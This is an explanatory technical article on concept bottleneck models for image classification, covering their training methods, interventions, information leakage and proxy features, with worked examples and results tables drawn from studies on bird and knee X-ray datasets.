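# Do concept bottleneck models learn the concepts they name?

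## What a concept bottleneck model is, and two ways a concept can fail

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that classifies its input in two steps. It first scores the input on a list of concepts that people chose and named beforehand, such as "curved beak" or "bone spur". It then predicts a label, such as the species of a bird, from those scores alone. Researchers built models of this kind for faces and animals as early as 2009, but networks trained straight from pixels to labels soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the design using modern networks, with a modest loss of accuracy or none, and most later work starts from their version.

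Concept bottleneck models are appealing because a person can check the concept scores behind a prediction and correct the wrong ones. Both uses assume that the score named "curved beak" measures whether a curved beak is present. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. The name comes from the training labels, and any computation that reproduces those labels satisfies the training objective.

### The model and a small example

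In symbols, the model is $f(g(x))$. The concept predictor $g$ maps an input $x$ to one score for each of $k$ concepts, and the label predictor $f$ maps those scores to a label. Suppose a model has to tell apart four invented, equally common species of bird, using three concepts:

| Species | Curved beak | Red wing | Spotted breast | Legs (not a concept) | Crown (not a concept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
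| A | yes | yes | no | yellow | yellow |
| B | yes | yes | no | black | yellow |
| C | no | yes | yes | black | grey |
| D | no | no | yes | black | grey |

For a photograph of a D, a good concept predictor might output 0.05 for the beak, 0.10 for the wing and 0.95 for the breast, and the label predictor would output D.

### Three ways to train it

Each training example consists of an input $x_i$, its true concepts $c_i$ and its true label $y_i$. A concept loss $L_C$ measures how far the scores are from the true concepts, and a label loss $L_Y$ measures how far the predicted label is from the true label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses.

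Independent training fits the two parts separately, and the label predictor sees only true concepts:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i), \qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$$

At test time $\hat f$ nevertheless receives the scores of $\hat g$, which can have a different distribution from the clean values it was trained on. Sequential training removes that mismatch. It fits $\hat g$ in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor on the scores $s_i$ that it produces:

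$$s_i=\hat g(x_i), \qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(s_i), y_i)$$

Joint training fits both parts at once:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i)+\lambda\, L_C(g(x_i), c_i)\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concept loss counts in training. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with no concept loss, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the model approaches the sequential one. Koh and colleagues used 1 for their X-ray task and 0.01 for their bird task. Of the three methods, only joint training lets errors in predicting the label change the concept predictor, so it can push the "curved beak" score towards whatever helps identify the species.

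### Soft scores, hard scores and interventions

The label predictor receives a soft concept as a real number and a hard concept as 0 or 1. The real number is usually a probability or a logit, the unbounded value that a network converts into a probability. Most published models use soft concepts because they give better label accuracy. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the lower accuracy of hard models partly to concept lists that omit something the label depends on.

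An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time and recomputes the label. If the model scores "red wing" at 0.8 on a photograph of a D, it will predict C. When a birder corrects "red wing" to "no", the prediction should change to D. If concepts are on a numerical scale, the true value can be copied in directly. If they are logits, it can't, because the logit for a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is infinite. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to the 5th percentile of its training values for "no" and the 95th for "yes". They also corrected related concepts together, so that one answer about wing colour sets "red wing", "black wing" and the other wing-colour concepts.

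These corrections change a number inside the model and imply nothing about causes in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's swelling score can still improve its prediction of the arthritis grade.

A concept embedding model (CEM) replaces the single number with a vector. In the version that Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced, the network computes two vectors from the image for each concept, $\hat c_i^{+}$ for "present" and $\hat c_i^{-}$ for "absent". It also computes a probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

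$$\hat c_i=\hat p_i\,\hat c_i^{+}+(1-\hat p_i)\,\hat c_i^{-}$$

An intervention sets $\hat p_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Joint training randomly replaces $\hat p_i$ with the true value so that the label predictor also learns from corrected values. The person sees only the probabilities, while the label predictor receives the vectors. Because both vectors are computed from the image, even a corrected concept can have a different vector for every photograph.

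### Mutual information and incomplete concept sets

Much of the later argument uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures in bits how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of four equally common species takes two bits. "Curved beak" splits the four into two pairs, so it supplies one bit. All three concepts together supply 1.5 bits on average, because they identify species C and species D but don't distinguish species A from species B.

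The missing half bit is in the photograph, in the colour of the legs. The concept set is therefore incomplete, which means that the input still holds information about the label once the concepts are known:

$$I(Y;X\mid C)>0$$

No label predictor can beat 75% accuracy on these birds, even with perfect knowledge of the three concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that concept bottleneck models rely on the implicit assumption that the concepts hold everything in the input that matters for the label, which does not hold here. One remedy is a side channel, which carries further information from the input to the label predictor outside the named concepts. This makes the effect of correcting a single concept harder to interpret, because the side channel may also carry evidence about that concept.

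### The two standard datasets

Most experiments use one of two datasets from the 2020 paper. Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers, not birding experts, marked 312 yes-or-no attributes on each photograph. Koh and colleagues smoothed these noisy marks by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were marked as showing black wings, all of them got that label. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112 concepts. The resulting labels are class-level, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 values, even if a branch hides the bird's tail.

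The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) provides 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. Each observation shows one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade of arthritis severity, merged into four levels. The ten concepts are graded features, recorded separately for the inner and outer side of the knee: bone spurs on the thigh bone and shin bone, hardening of each bone, and narrowing of the joint space. Each image has its own concept labels, so two knees with the same severity can differ in their concepts. But apart from joint-space narrowing, the project assessed these features only in participants who showed arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers filled in zeros for everyone else.

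### Leakage and proxies

A concept can fail to match its name in two ways, and the invented birds show that they are independent.

Leakage is information in a concept's score or vector that the concept's true value does not contain. Suppose the beak of species A hooks more sharply than that of species B. A concept predictor might then give "curved beak" a score of 0.95 on every A, 0.85 on every B and 0.05 on all other birds. The predictor has used only the beak, and any cut-off between 0.05 and 0.85 reproduces the human labels. Yet the score also separates A from B, which the true concept does not. The score carries 1.5 bits of information about the species, compared with one bit for the true concept. A label predictor trained on such scores can reach 100% accuracy where the true concepts allow only 75%.

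Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this condition as $I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$, where $\hat C_i$ is the score or vector and $C_i$ the true concept. A score can also leak information about a different concept, when $I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j)$. Both kinds of leakage can occur even when the concept predictor is trained without species labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explain in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a soft score depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and that distance varies among inputs with the same true value.

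A proxy is a feature that co-occurs with the concept in the training data and that the model uses to predict it, though a person would not count it as evidence. In the table, every bird with a curved beak has a yellow crown. A curved-beak predictor could output exactly 1 for a yellow crown and exactly 0 for a grey one. On these birds its output always equals the true label, so it carries the same information as the concept and leaks nothing. But because it doesn't use the beak, the score stays at 1 when the beak is covered, and falls to 0 for a young A whose crown is still grey, even though its curved beak is visible.

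Both predictors have perfect concept accuracy on the four species, for different reasons. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which rewards each component for encoding all of its concept but does not require it to encode only that concept. In the worst case, a component could encode the whole input and still satisfy the concept loss. Concept accuracy can also miss proxies, because the test photographs usually share the coincidences of the training photographs. Koh and colleagues warned in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can have high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

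Class-level labels make it easy for both failures to occur together. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, observe that a model which recognises the species can reach 100% concept accuracy on CUB by looking up the species' attributes, without detecting any of them in the image.

Papers often conflate the two failures. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports a test for leakage alongside heat maps of the image regions behind each concept, and uses the word "proxies" for scores that carry label information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* calls leakage "an instance of shortcut learning", the general term for reliance on convenient coincidences in the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga objects to equating the two because shortcuts affect all deep networks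 and should be studied as a general problem.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) also separates the two, although one of its measures is called "locality leakage". A model respects locality if it predicts each concept only from the part of the input that determines it. In the paper's example, a model that scores "red fruit" from the presence of a fruit bowl violates locality. A model can respect locality and still rely on a proxy, for example by inferring a curved beak from the beak's colour.

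The distinction matters when someone corrects a concept score. The leaky model correctly classifies a photograph of a B from its beak score of 0.85. If a birder confirms that the beak is curved and the software raises the score to 0.95, the model wrongly answers A, even though the birder was right about the beak. With the crown-based predictor, correcting the young A's beak score from 0 to 1 has the intended effect, but only because the predictor's outputs always equalled the true concept during training. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a label predictor trained on scores that track the species will treat "curved beak" as evidence of species, even when a correction to that score is based on the beak alone.

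### What matching a human meaning could involve

In the weakest sense, a concept matches its name if its scores agree with the labels people give. Concept accuracy measures this agreement directly, and Koh and colleagues used it to estimate whether interventions on a model would be meaningful. Both the leaky score and the crown-based score meet this standard.

On a stricter reading, a concept score must be based on the evidence a person would use. The score for "curved beak" should depend on the beak and change when the beak does. The crown-based score fails this test, while the leaky one passes.

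One can also require that the concept play the role in the decision that a person would give it. In the table, "spotted breast" is the exact reverse of "curved beak", so a label predictor could ignore the beak score and lose no accuracy. A birder who tells these species apart by their beaks would then find that changing the beak score doesn't change the predicted species, even though the score is correct and drawn from the beak. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this requirement as "intended semantics". The learned concepts must equal the true ones, apart from reordering or one-to-one recoding, and the label predictor must undo any recoding and then apply the true rule.

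In their example, a model receives pictures of two digits and must decide whether the sum is odd. The training set has no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. Without concept labels, the model can learn only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0) and subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair but the wrong answer for every missing pair. Interventions can partly check this sense of matching by showing whether the label responds to a concept as an expert would expect.

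None of the three readings specifies whose meaning of a concept counts. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) point out that a concept can have a familiar name but a meaning incompatible with the user's. CUB contains a small example, in which some crowdworkers recorded a species' belly as red and others recorded it as "rufous", a reddish brown.

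## The view that human labels give the concepts their meaning

The most direct reason to trust a score named "curved beak" is that people labelled curved beaks and the network learned to reproduce their labels. Researchers relied on this reasoning well before 2020. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for attributes such as "smiling" and "bags under eyes". Online workers supplied the labels, and the researchers kept a label only if three workers agreed on it. To decide whether two photographs showed the same person, the researchers compared only the classifiers' scores. On a standard face benchmark, the method's error rate was about 24% lower than the best earlier one.

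In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, recognised kinds of animal for which their system had no training photographs. They used a table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each kind of animal. This is some evidence that the scores measured the attributes they were named after, because an attribute learned from some animals had to apply to others. The face experiment is weaker evidence. Kumar and colleagues also built classifiers with no attribute names, which measured how closely a nose or mouth resembled that of a reference person. These cut errors by 26%, slightly more than the named attributes did, so a score can evidently be useful even if nobody can put its meaning into words.

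### The argument from supervision

Koh and colleagues made the case for modern networks. Their argument has three steps:

1. Training fits each unit in the bottleneck to human labels for one named concept, so a low error on new images indicates that the unit tracks the concept.
2. The label predictor receives the scores of these units and nothing else.
3. An explanation in terms of the concepts is therefore an explanation of how the model reached its decision.

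The argument is strongest against the alternative of training an ordinary network and looking for concepts in it afterwards. A probe may find a combination of units that predicts "narrow joint space", but nobody knows how to change the network's activations to alter only that concept, so it is hard to test whether the concept affected the prediction. Koh and colleagues call interpretations found this way "suggestive but fraught". In a bottleneck model, a radiologist can change the joint-space score and see whether the model still predicts severe arthritis.

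The architecture guarantees the second step, but only for scores. If two images $x$ and $x'$ get the same scores, they must get the same label:

$$g(x)=g(x')\ \Rightarrow\ f(g(x))=f(g(x'))$$

An explanation by concepts also requires that two images with the same true concepts get the same label, which follows only if the true concepts fix the scores. The argument therefore depends on the first step. Koh and colleagues stated its condition carefully: a model aligns with the true concepts if it has perfect concept accuracy "across all possible inputs". In practice, they proposed estimating alignment from accuracy on held-out images, which resemble the training images.

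### Accuracy on labels and concepts

The 2020 experiments used image networks that were already several years old, Inception-v3 for the birds and ResNet-18 for the knees. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but later evaluations followed the same pattern. The table gives the share of wrong answers for the birds and the root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical size of a mistake, for the knees. The arthritis grade runs from 0 to 3, and the researchers rescaled each knee concept to have a standard deviation of 1.

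| Model | Arthritis grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the knee task. It lowered accuracy on the bird task by two to seven percentage points, and joint training closed most of that gap. The bottleneck models also predicted the concepts much better than probes on a standard network did. Any model can have a low raw error on the bird concepts, because "no" labels outnumber "yes" labels about nine to one for the average concept. But the bottleneck models also had a higher F1 score, which ignores correct "no" predictions, at 0.92 against 0.77 for the probe.

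The concept errors support matching in the weakest sense, which is agreement with the labels people give. For most of the knee concepts, that means agreement with a single radiologist, since only the arthritis grade and the joint-space narrowing had a second reader. For the birds, it means agreement with the majority opinion about a species. The label errors don't directly support any of the three senses and show only that the design loses little accuracy in predicting the final label.

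Koh and colleagues also found that a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the knee data matched a standard network trained on all of it. They offered a partial explanation from linear regression. Suppose the input has $d$ dimensions, the $k$ concepts are linear functions of it with noise variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the label is a linear function of the concepts with noise variance $\sigma_Y^2$. Write $s=\sigma_Y^2/(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2)$ for the label's share of the total noise. As the training set grows, the error above the unavoidable minimum satisfies

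$$\frac{\text{excess error, independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error, standard model}}\ \le\ 1-s\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)$$

With noiseless concepts, $s$ is 1 and the bound is $k/d$, so ten concepts and a thousand input dimensions would cut the excess error to a hundredth. The derivation assumes that the input affects the label only through the concepts. This is a reasonable approximation for arthritis, where radiologists use these same features to assign the grade, and the argument from supervision is most convincing there. The assumption is less obviously true for classifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes.

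### Correcting the concepts

If the scores represent the concepts they are named after, correcting a wrong score should improve the prediction. Koh and colleagues tested this by simulating an expert who replaced the model's scores with the true values from the dataset. In the knee X-ray task, they corrected concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the predicted grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, they corrected groups of related concepts in random order and had to correct several groups to get a large improvement.

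They reported the bird results as curves. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) later reran the experiment and gave numbers in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. They measured the species accuracy of a jointly trained model that passes on probabilities instead of logits, using clean photographs and photographs in which random noise had corrupted up to a tenth of the colour values.

| Concept groups corrected | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
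|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 71.0% | 80.4% | 90.4% | 95.4% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| Noisy photographs | 14.4% | 38.3% | 77.6% | 91.9% | 96.6% | 98.0% |

The two rows end at the same number because a fully corrected model of this kind no longer uses the photograph. The 98% measures only how well the label predictor can identify a species from its attributes. Even at 40%, much of the identification must come from the corrected values, since the model can recognise few of the noisy photographs without corrections.

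Interventions thus provide evidence of matching in the sense that concerns a concept's role in the decision, because correcting concepts moves the label, on average, in the direction an expert would want. They provide little evidence about how the concept predictor arrived at its scores, because an intervention discards those scores. The studies also simulated the expert's corrections without a radiologist or birder. Koh and colleagues called the bird results optimistic because they assumed that experts never misidentify a concept and that birds of one species never differ. Corrections also don't always help. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which tests models on an artificial task of classifying robots, reports that most models became more accurate after corrections to the task's true concepts but could become less accurate when the concept set came from an automated method.

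### Changing the background

Koh and colleagues also tested directly whether the network used the background as a shortcut. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, assigning each species its own randomly chosen type of place. They then shuffled the assignments for testing, so robins might all appear against the sky in training but on grass in the test. A network that had learned to recognise the sky instead of the bird would then fail.

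The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential model. The researchers attribute the difference to many species sharing each concept. Birds with black wings appear against many types of background during training, so the background predicts "black wing" poorly even when it predicts the species perfectly.

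This is the only 2020 experiment that bears on whether a score depends on the evidence a person would use, and it only partly supports the claim that it does. The bottleneck models relied on the background less than the standard network did. They probably still relied on it somewhat, since their concept error was about 7%, roughly double the error on the original photographs. However, pasted birds may just be harder to recognise.

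The test also left every bird intact, so a model that infers a curved beak from a yellow crown would pass, because the crown and beak still appear together on the new background. The test artificially paired backgrounds with species, not with individual concepts. *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a later version with coloured backgrounds that has the same limitation, since it also assigns the colours by species.

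The results are worse when the coincidence involves a concept. In an experiment in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), models had to tell odd digits from even ones, with colour as one of the concepts. All the odd digits were green in training, and all the even ones were green in testing. Every model learned the false link between colour and parity, including the one designed to resist it. That model recovered to about 90% accuracy only after the researchers supplied the correct digit. Koh and colleagues had called their own test a toy experiment and written that they did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

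### Early signs of trouble in the training comparison

The comparison of training methods contained evidence against the argument's first step. On the birds, joint training lowered the species error by more than four points relative to sequential training, but it lowered the concept error by only 0.3 points, or about one wrong concept in every three photographs. Somewhat better concepts could account for part of the gain. If they accounted for all of it, the joint model should have benefited from corrections to its concepts at least as much as the other models did. Instead it benefited least, and in its standard form, which passes on logits, the corrections did not improve its accuracy.

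Koh and colleagues suspected a problem with their percentile method of correcting logits, so they retrained the joint model to pass on probabilities instead. Corrections then worked better, but the species error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They attributed the rise to harder optimisation. Another possibility is that the logits had been carrying useful information beyond the concepts. Later researchers tested this by giving a model a single concept.

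The knee results suggest the same. When the researchers gave the concept loss very little weight in joint training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Even with normal weights, the independent model, whose label predictor had learned from true concepts, was slightly worse than the others before any correction and the best after all ten concepts were corrected. The other label predictors had adapted to the predicted scores and did less well when given the true values. This would be expected if the scores contained extra information, but ordinary prediction errors would also create a mismatch between scores and true values, so the result is inconclusive.

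In another experiment, the researchers replaced the knee model's label predictor, a small neural network, with a linear one. In the independent and sequential models, this left the concept predictor unchanged, and label accuracy before correction was similar. But corrections became less effective, for reasons the researchers could not explain. They concluded that label and concept accuracy together are "insufficient for determining how effective test-time intervention will be", which weakens their own proposal to judge the validity of interventions from concept accuracy. They also wrote that joint training allows "the model's version of the concepts" to be refined to improve predictive performance, which suggests that this version can differ from the human one.

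### The same measures in 2025 and 2026

The argument from supervision still shapes how researchers present and compare these models. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) list many known failures, yet write that because human labels supervise the concepts completely, "there is significant trust in model predictions". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues define "concept fidelity" as the accuracy of a model's explanations, and measure it by how well the scores separate images labelled "yes" from those labelled "no".

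*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) repeats the argument's second step almost unchanged and compares models first by concept and label accuracy. On CUB, the new design scores 96.1% for concepts and 72.4% for labels, against 95.2% and 67.3% for an ordinary hard model. Park and the 2020 paper also measure the effect of interventions, and Park tests for leakage. But the main CUB results in both papers are concept and label accuracy, and Saralajew and colleagues dispute what those accuracies measure.

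Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) confirm in *CBM-Bench* that researchers still judge most models by these two accuracies alone, and their results show how misleading that can be. One of their datasets, PartImageNet, has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all coarse parts of objects. A classifier given the true concepts predicts the right class about 12% of the time. Hard models reach 9% or 10%, as expected. The standard soft model reaches 71%, with a concept accuracy of 99%. A ranking by the two accuracies would put it far ahead of the hard models, although most of its correct answers cannot come from the presence or absence of the 40 parts.

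## The view that concept scores carry more than the concept

On PartImageNet, the soft model's label predictor received only the concept scores, so its extra accuracy must have come from them. Many researchers conclude that such scores hold information beyond the concepts they name. On this view, the leakage follows from representing a yes-or-no fact as a real number, so it can occur in any soft model, however accurately the model predicts its concepts.

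### Telling cats from dogs by fur and tail

Havasi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that tells cats from dogs using two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Almost all cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts don't help distinguish them. But the concept predictor can score fur slightly higher than tail when it recognises a cat, and do the reverse when it recognises a dog. The label predictor then only has to compare the two scores.

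Joint training favours concept scores that carry extra information, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model gives cats 0.99 for fur and 0.97 for tail, and gives dogs 0.97 for fur and 0.99 for tail. Both scores correctly round to "yes" for every animal, so concept accuracy is perfect. The usual loss for a concept is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Compared with scoring 0.99 on both concepts, lowering one score to 0.97 adds 0.02 to the concept loss. But the scores now distinguish cats from dogs, so the label loss can fall from 0.69, the value for a coin flip, to about 0.01. If the two losses count equally, the fall in label loss is more than thirty times the rise in concept loss. With the concept-loss weight of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for their birds, the rise is negligible.

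Passing on logits instead of probabilities makes the difference easier to exploit. The probabilities 0.99 and 0.97 are only 0.02 apart, but their logits are 4.6 and 3.5. A linear label predictor can separate the two animals with about 99% confidence using logit weights of roughly +4 on fur and −4 on tail. With probabilities, it would need weights of about 230. Consistent with this, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) found that strengthening the concept loss reduced leakage less in models that pass on logits than in models that pass on probabilities.

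Someone inspecting the cat-and-dog model would see correct concepts and a correct label, but not how the model got from one to the other. As with the leaky beak score, correcting a concept score to its true value can make the label wrong. Setting a dog's fur score to 1 makes the model predict "cat".

### Distance from the boundary

Joint training rewards the concept predictor for encoding the label. Margeloiu and colleagues therefore expected training it without labels to avoid the problem, but Mahinpei and colleagues showed that it doesn't and gave a geometric explanation.

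In its last step, a typical concept predictor takes a weighted sum of internal features $h(x)$ and squashes it into a probability. The inputs that score exactly 0.5 lie on a flat surface in the space of features, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. If $d(x)$ is the signed distance from that surface, the score is

$$s(x)=\sigma\big(w^\top h(x)+b\big)=\sigma\big(\lVert w\rVert\, d(x)\big)$$

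where $\sigma$ is the squashing function. Rounding this score to 0 or 1 keeps the side and throws the distance away. With several concepts, the label predictor receives several distances, and together these can locate an input quite precisely among the others. Nobody has to train the model to do this. The layout of the data survives because nothing in the concept loss removes it.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*. They drew points from four clusters in a plane and gave each cluster a concept value and a label, chosen so that knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. The horizontal axis separates "yes" from "no". The last column below gives the score at each cluster's centre, with $\lVert w\rVert = 1$.

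| Cluster centre | True concept | Label | Distance from boundary | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | no | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | no | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | yes | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

All four scores differ, so a flexible label predictor can recover the label from them. In the experiment, a predictor that compared each score with the most similar training scores was right 86% of the time, but only about half the time when the scores were rounded. In another version, every point had the concept value "no". The concept predictor placed its boundary beyond all the data, but the points still lay at different distances from it. Label accuracy was 98% with unrounded scores and 47% with rounded ones.

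### One concept at a time on knee X-rays

If models use only the meaning of their concepts, a model with a single concept should predict the label about as well as that concept allows. Margeloiu and colleagues tested this on the knee X-rays by training models with each of the ten concepts alone. They compared these models with an "oracle" that predicts the arthritis grade from the radiologist's value for the same concept. The table gives the error (RMSE) on the four-level grade.

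| Model | One concept (lowest to highest error) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle (true concepts) | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

For every concept, the joint model predicts the grade better from that concept alone than the oracle does. It does nearly as well with one concept as with ten, and its best single-concept error equals the 0.44 of the standard network in the 2020 paper. This is likely because the grade is a single number between 0 and 3, which one real-valued score can encode. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that in the joint model "there is no concept bottleneck". However, they did not report concept errors for these models, so the test can't show whether the score still tracked "bone spur" while carrying extra information, or mostly encoded the arthritis grade.

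They described the sequential and independent models as similar to the oracle, and explained that the layers before the concept layer in these models are not trained to predict the grade. But the sequential model matched the oracle on one concept and beat it on the other nine, by 0.02 to 0.09, although its concept predictor never saw a grade. A predicted concept should not be more useful than the true one unless it contains extra information. Some of that information may be harmless, since radiologists grade bone spurs in whole numbers and a continuous score can record their size more finely. The geometric explanation also predicts this.

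According to the paper's text, correcting concepts works less well in joint and sequential models than in independent ones, but according to its figure caption, it works better. The figure is copied from Koh and colleagues, whose independent model did best on both tasks after full correction, so the caption is wrong.

### Odd and even without the relevant digits

Mahinpei and colleagues tested a case in which the correct concept values could not help. They trained models to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even. They used the concepts "is 4" and "is 5" but removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. The correct concept values were therefore always "no", so a label predictor that relied on them would be right 50% of the time on the balanced set. With sequential training, a label predictor that received the predicted scores instead was right 69% of the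 time. Reaching that accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no question requires at least 0.11 bits of information about the answer, all of which is leakage.

The researchers traced the information to the layout of the images. They computed the first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most. The "is 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with this component, and the "is 5" score had a correlation of −0.67. The component alone was enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy, so the two scores had passed on an approximate measure of something that helps predict parity.

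One objection to the original test is that a network can't learn what a 4 is without seeing one. Lockhart and colleagues repeated that test and got 67% accuracy with soft scores and about 50% with hard ones. They then ran it with no digits missing. The concepts identify two of the ten digits, which gives the answer for a fifth of the images, and guessing gets half of the rest, so true concepts allow 60%. Hard scores reached 59.6% and soft scores 64.2%. Leakage fell from about 17 points to between four and five, but did not disappear. Using concepts with no examples evidently exaggerated the effect in the original test.

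Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, took the opposite approach and trained the concept predictor only on 4s and 5s. Its scores then separated odd from even among the other eight digits with about 64% accuracy. In a second test, they trained on simple shapes that varied in form, size and rotation but stayed in almost the same place. The learned scores revealed the position of shapes that did move with about 90% accuracy. Marconato and colleagues attribute leakage to variation in the test images that was absent when the model learned its concepts. That fits their own experiments well, but it doesn't explain the original result, where the training and test images contained the same eight digits, or the version with no digits missing.

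### Meaningless concepts that predict the label

A second demonstration by Mahinpei and colleagues shows that a concept layer may filter out very little. Each input had two features and belonged to one of three mutually exclusive concepts. About 60% of the inputs were labeled positive, and the boundary between positive and negative labels cut across the concepts.

| What the label predictor received | Label accuracy |
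|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concepts, squashed into the range 0 to 1 | 89.5% |
| Predicted concepts, unsquashed | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

The concept predictor chose the right concept only 87% of the time, yet its scores were far more useful than the true concepts. Because exactly one concept applies to each input, the three scores contain only two independent numbers, but two are enough to describe a point with two features. When the researchers plotted the scores, they saw the original data, slightly stretched, with the label boundary mostly intact. Squashing the scores distorted the data more and lowered the accuracy by about six points. The choice of squashing function is unrelated to the concepts, so a small loss of accuracy from adding a bottleneck is poor evidence that the concepts suit the task.

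The third demonstration used meaningless concepts. The researchers took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values. Each "concept" was which side of one boundary an image fell on. They then predicted whether the digit was odd or even, using either the true sides (hard) or the scores of a network trained to predict those sides (soft), and averaged the results over ten runs.

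| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A network working directly from the pixels reaches 99%. With 100 soft scores, most of the relevant information has passed through a layer of meaningless concepts. The advantage of soft scores over hard concepts keeps growing because each new score adds another distance.

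Mahinpei and colleagues also took the hard column as a warning that hard concepts can encode more than intended. This differs from leakage, because a concept's true value carries no information beyond the concept itself. The set-up may have made the random concepts more informative than they sound. Every pixel had a positive weight, so each concept depended heavily on how much ink an image contained, and 0 and 6 usually take more ink than 1 and 7. Still, high label accuracy in either column doesn't show that the concepts are the right ones for the task.

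### A missing concept, worked by hand

In practice, concept lists are more often incomplete than meaningless. For their fourth demonstration, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and mixed them into seven input features. The three concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is "yes" if at least two numbers are positive. One model had only the first two concepts. We can calculate exactly the best accuracy those two concepts allow.

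| First two concepts | Share of cases | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1/4 | always yes |
| One positive | 1/2 | yes half the time, depending on the third |
| Neither positive | 1/4 | always no |

The best strategy is right in the first and last rows and has to guess in the middle one:

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac14+\tfrac14+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$$

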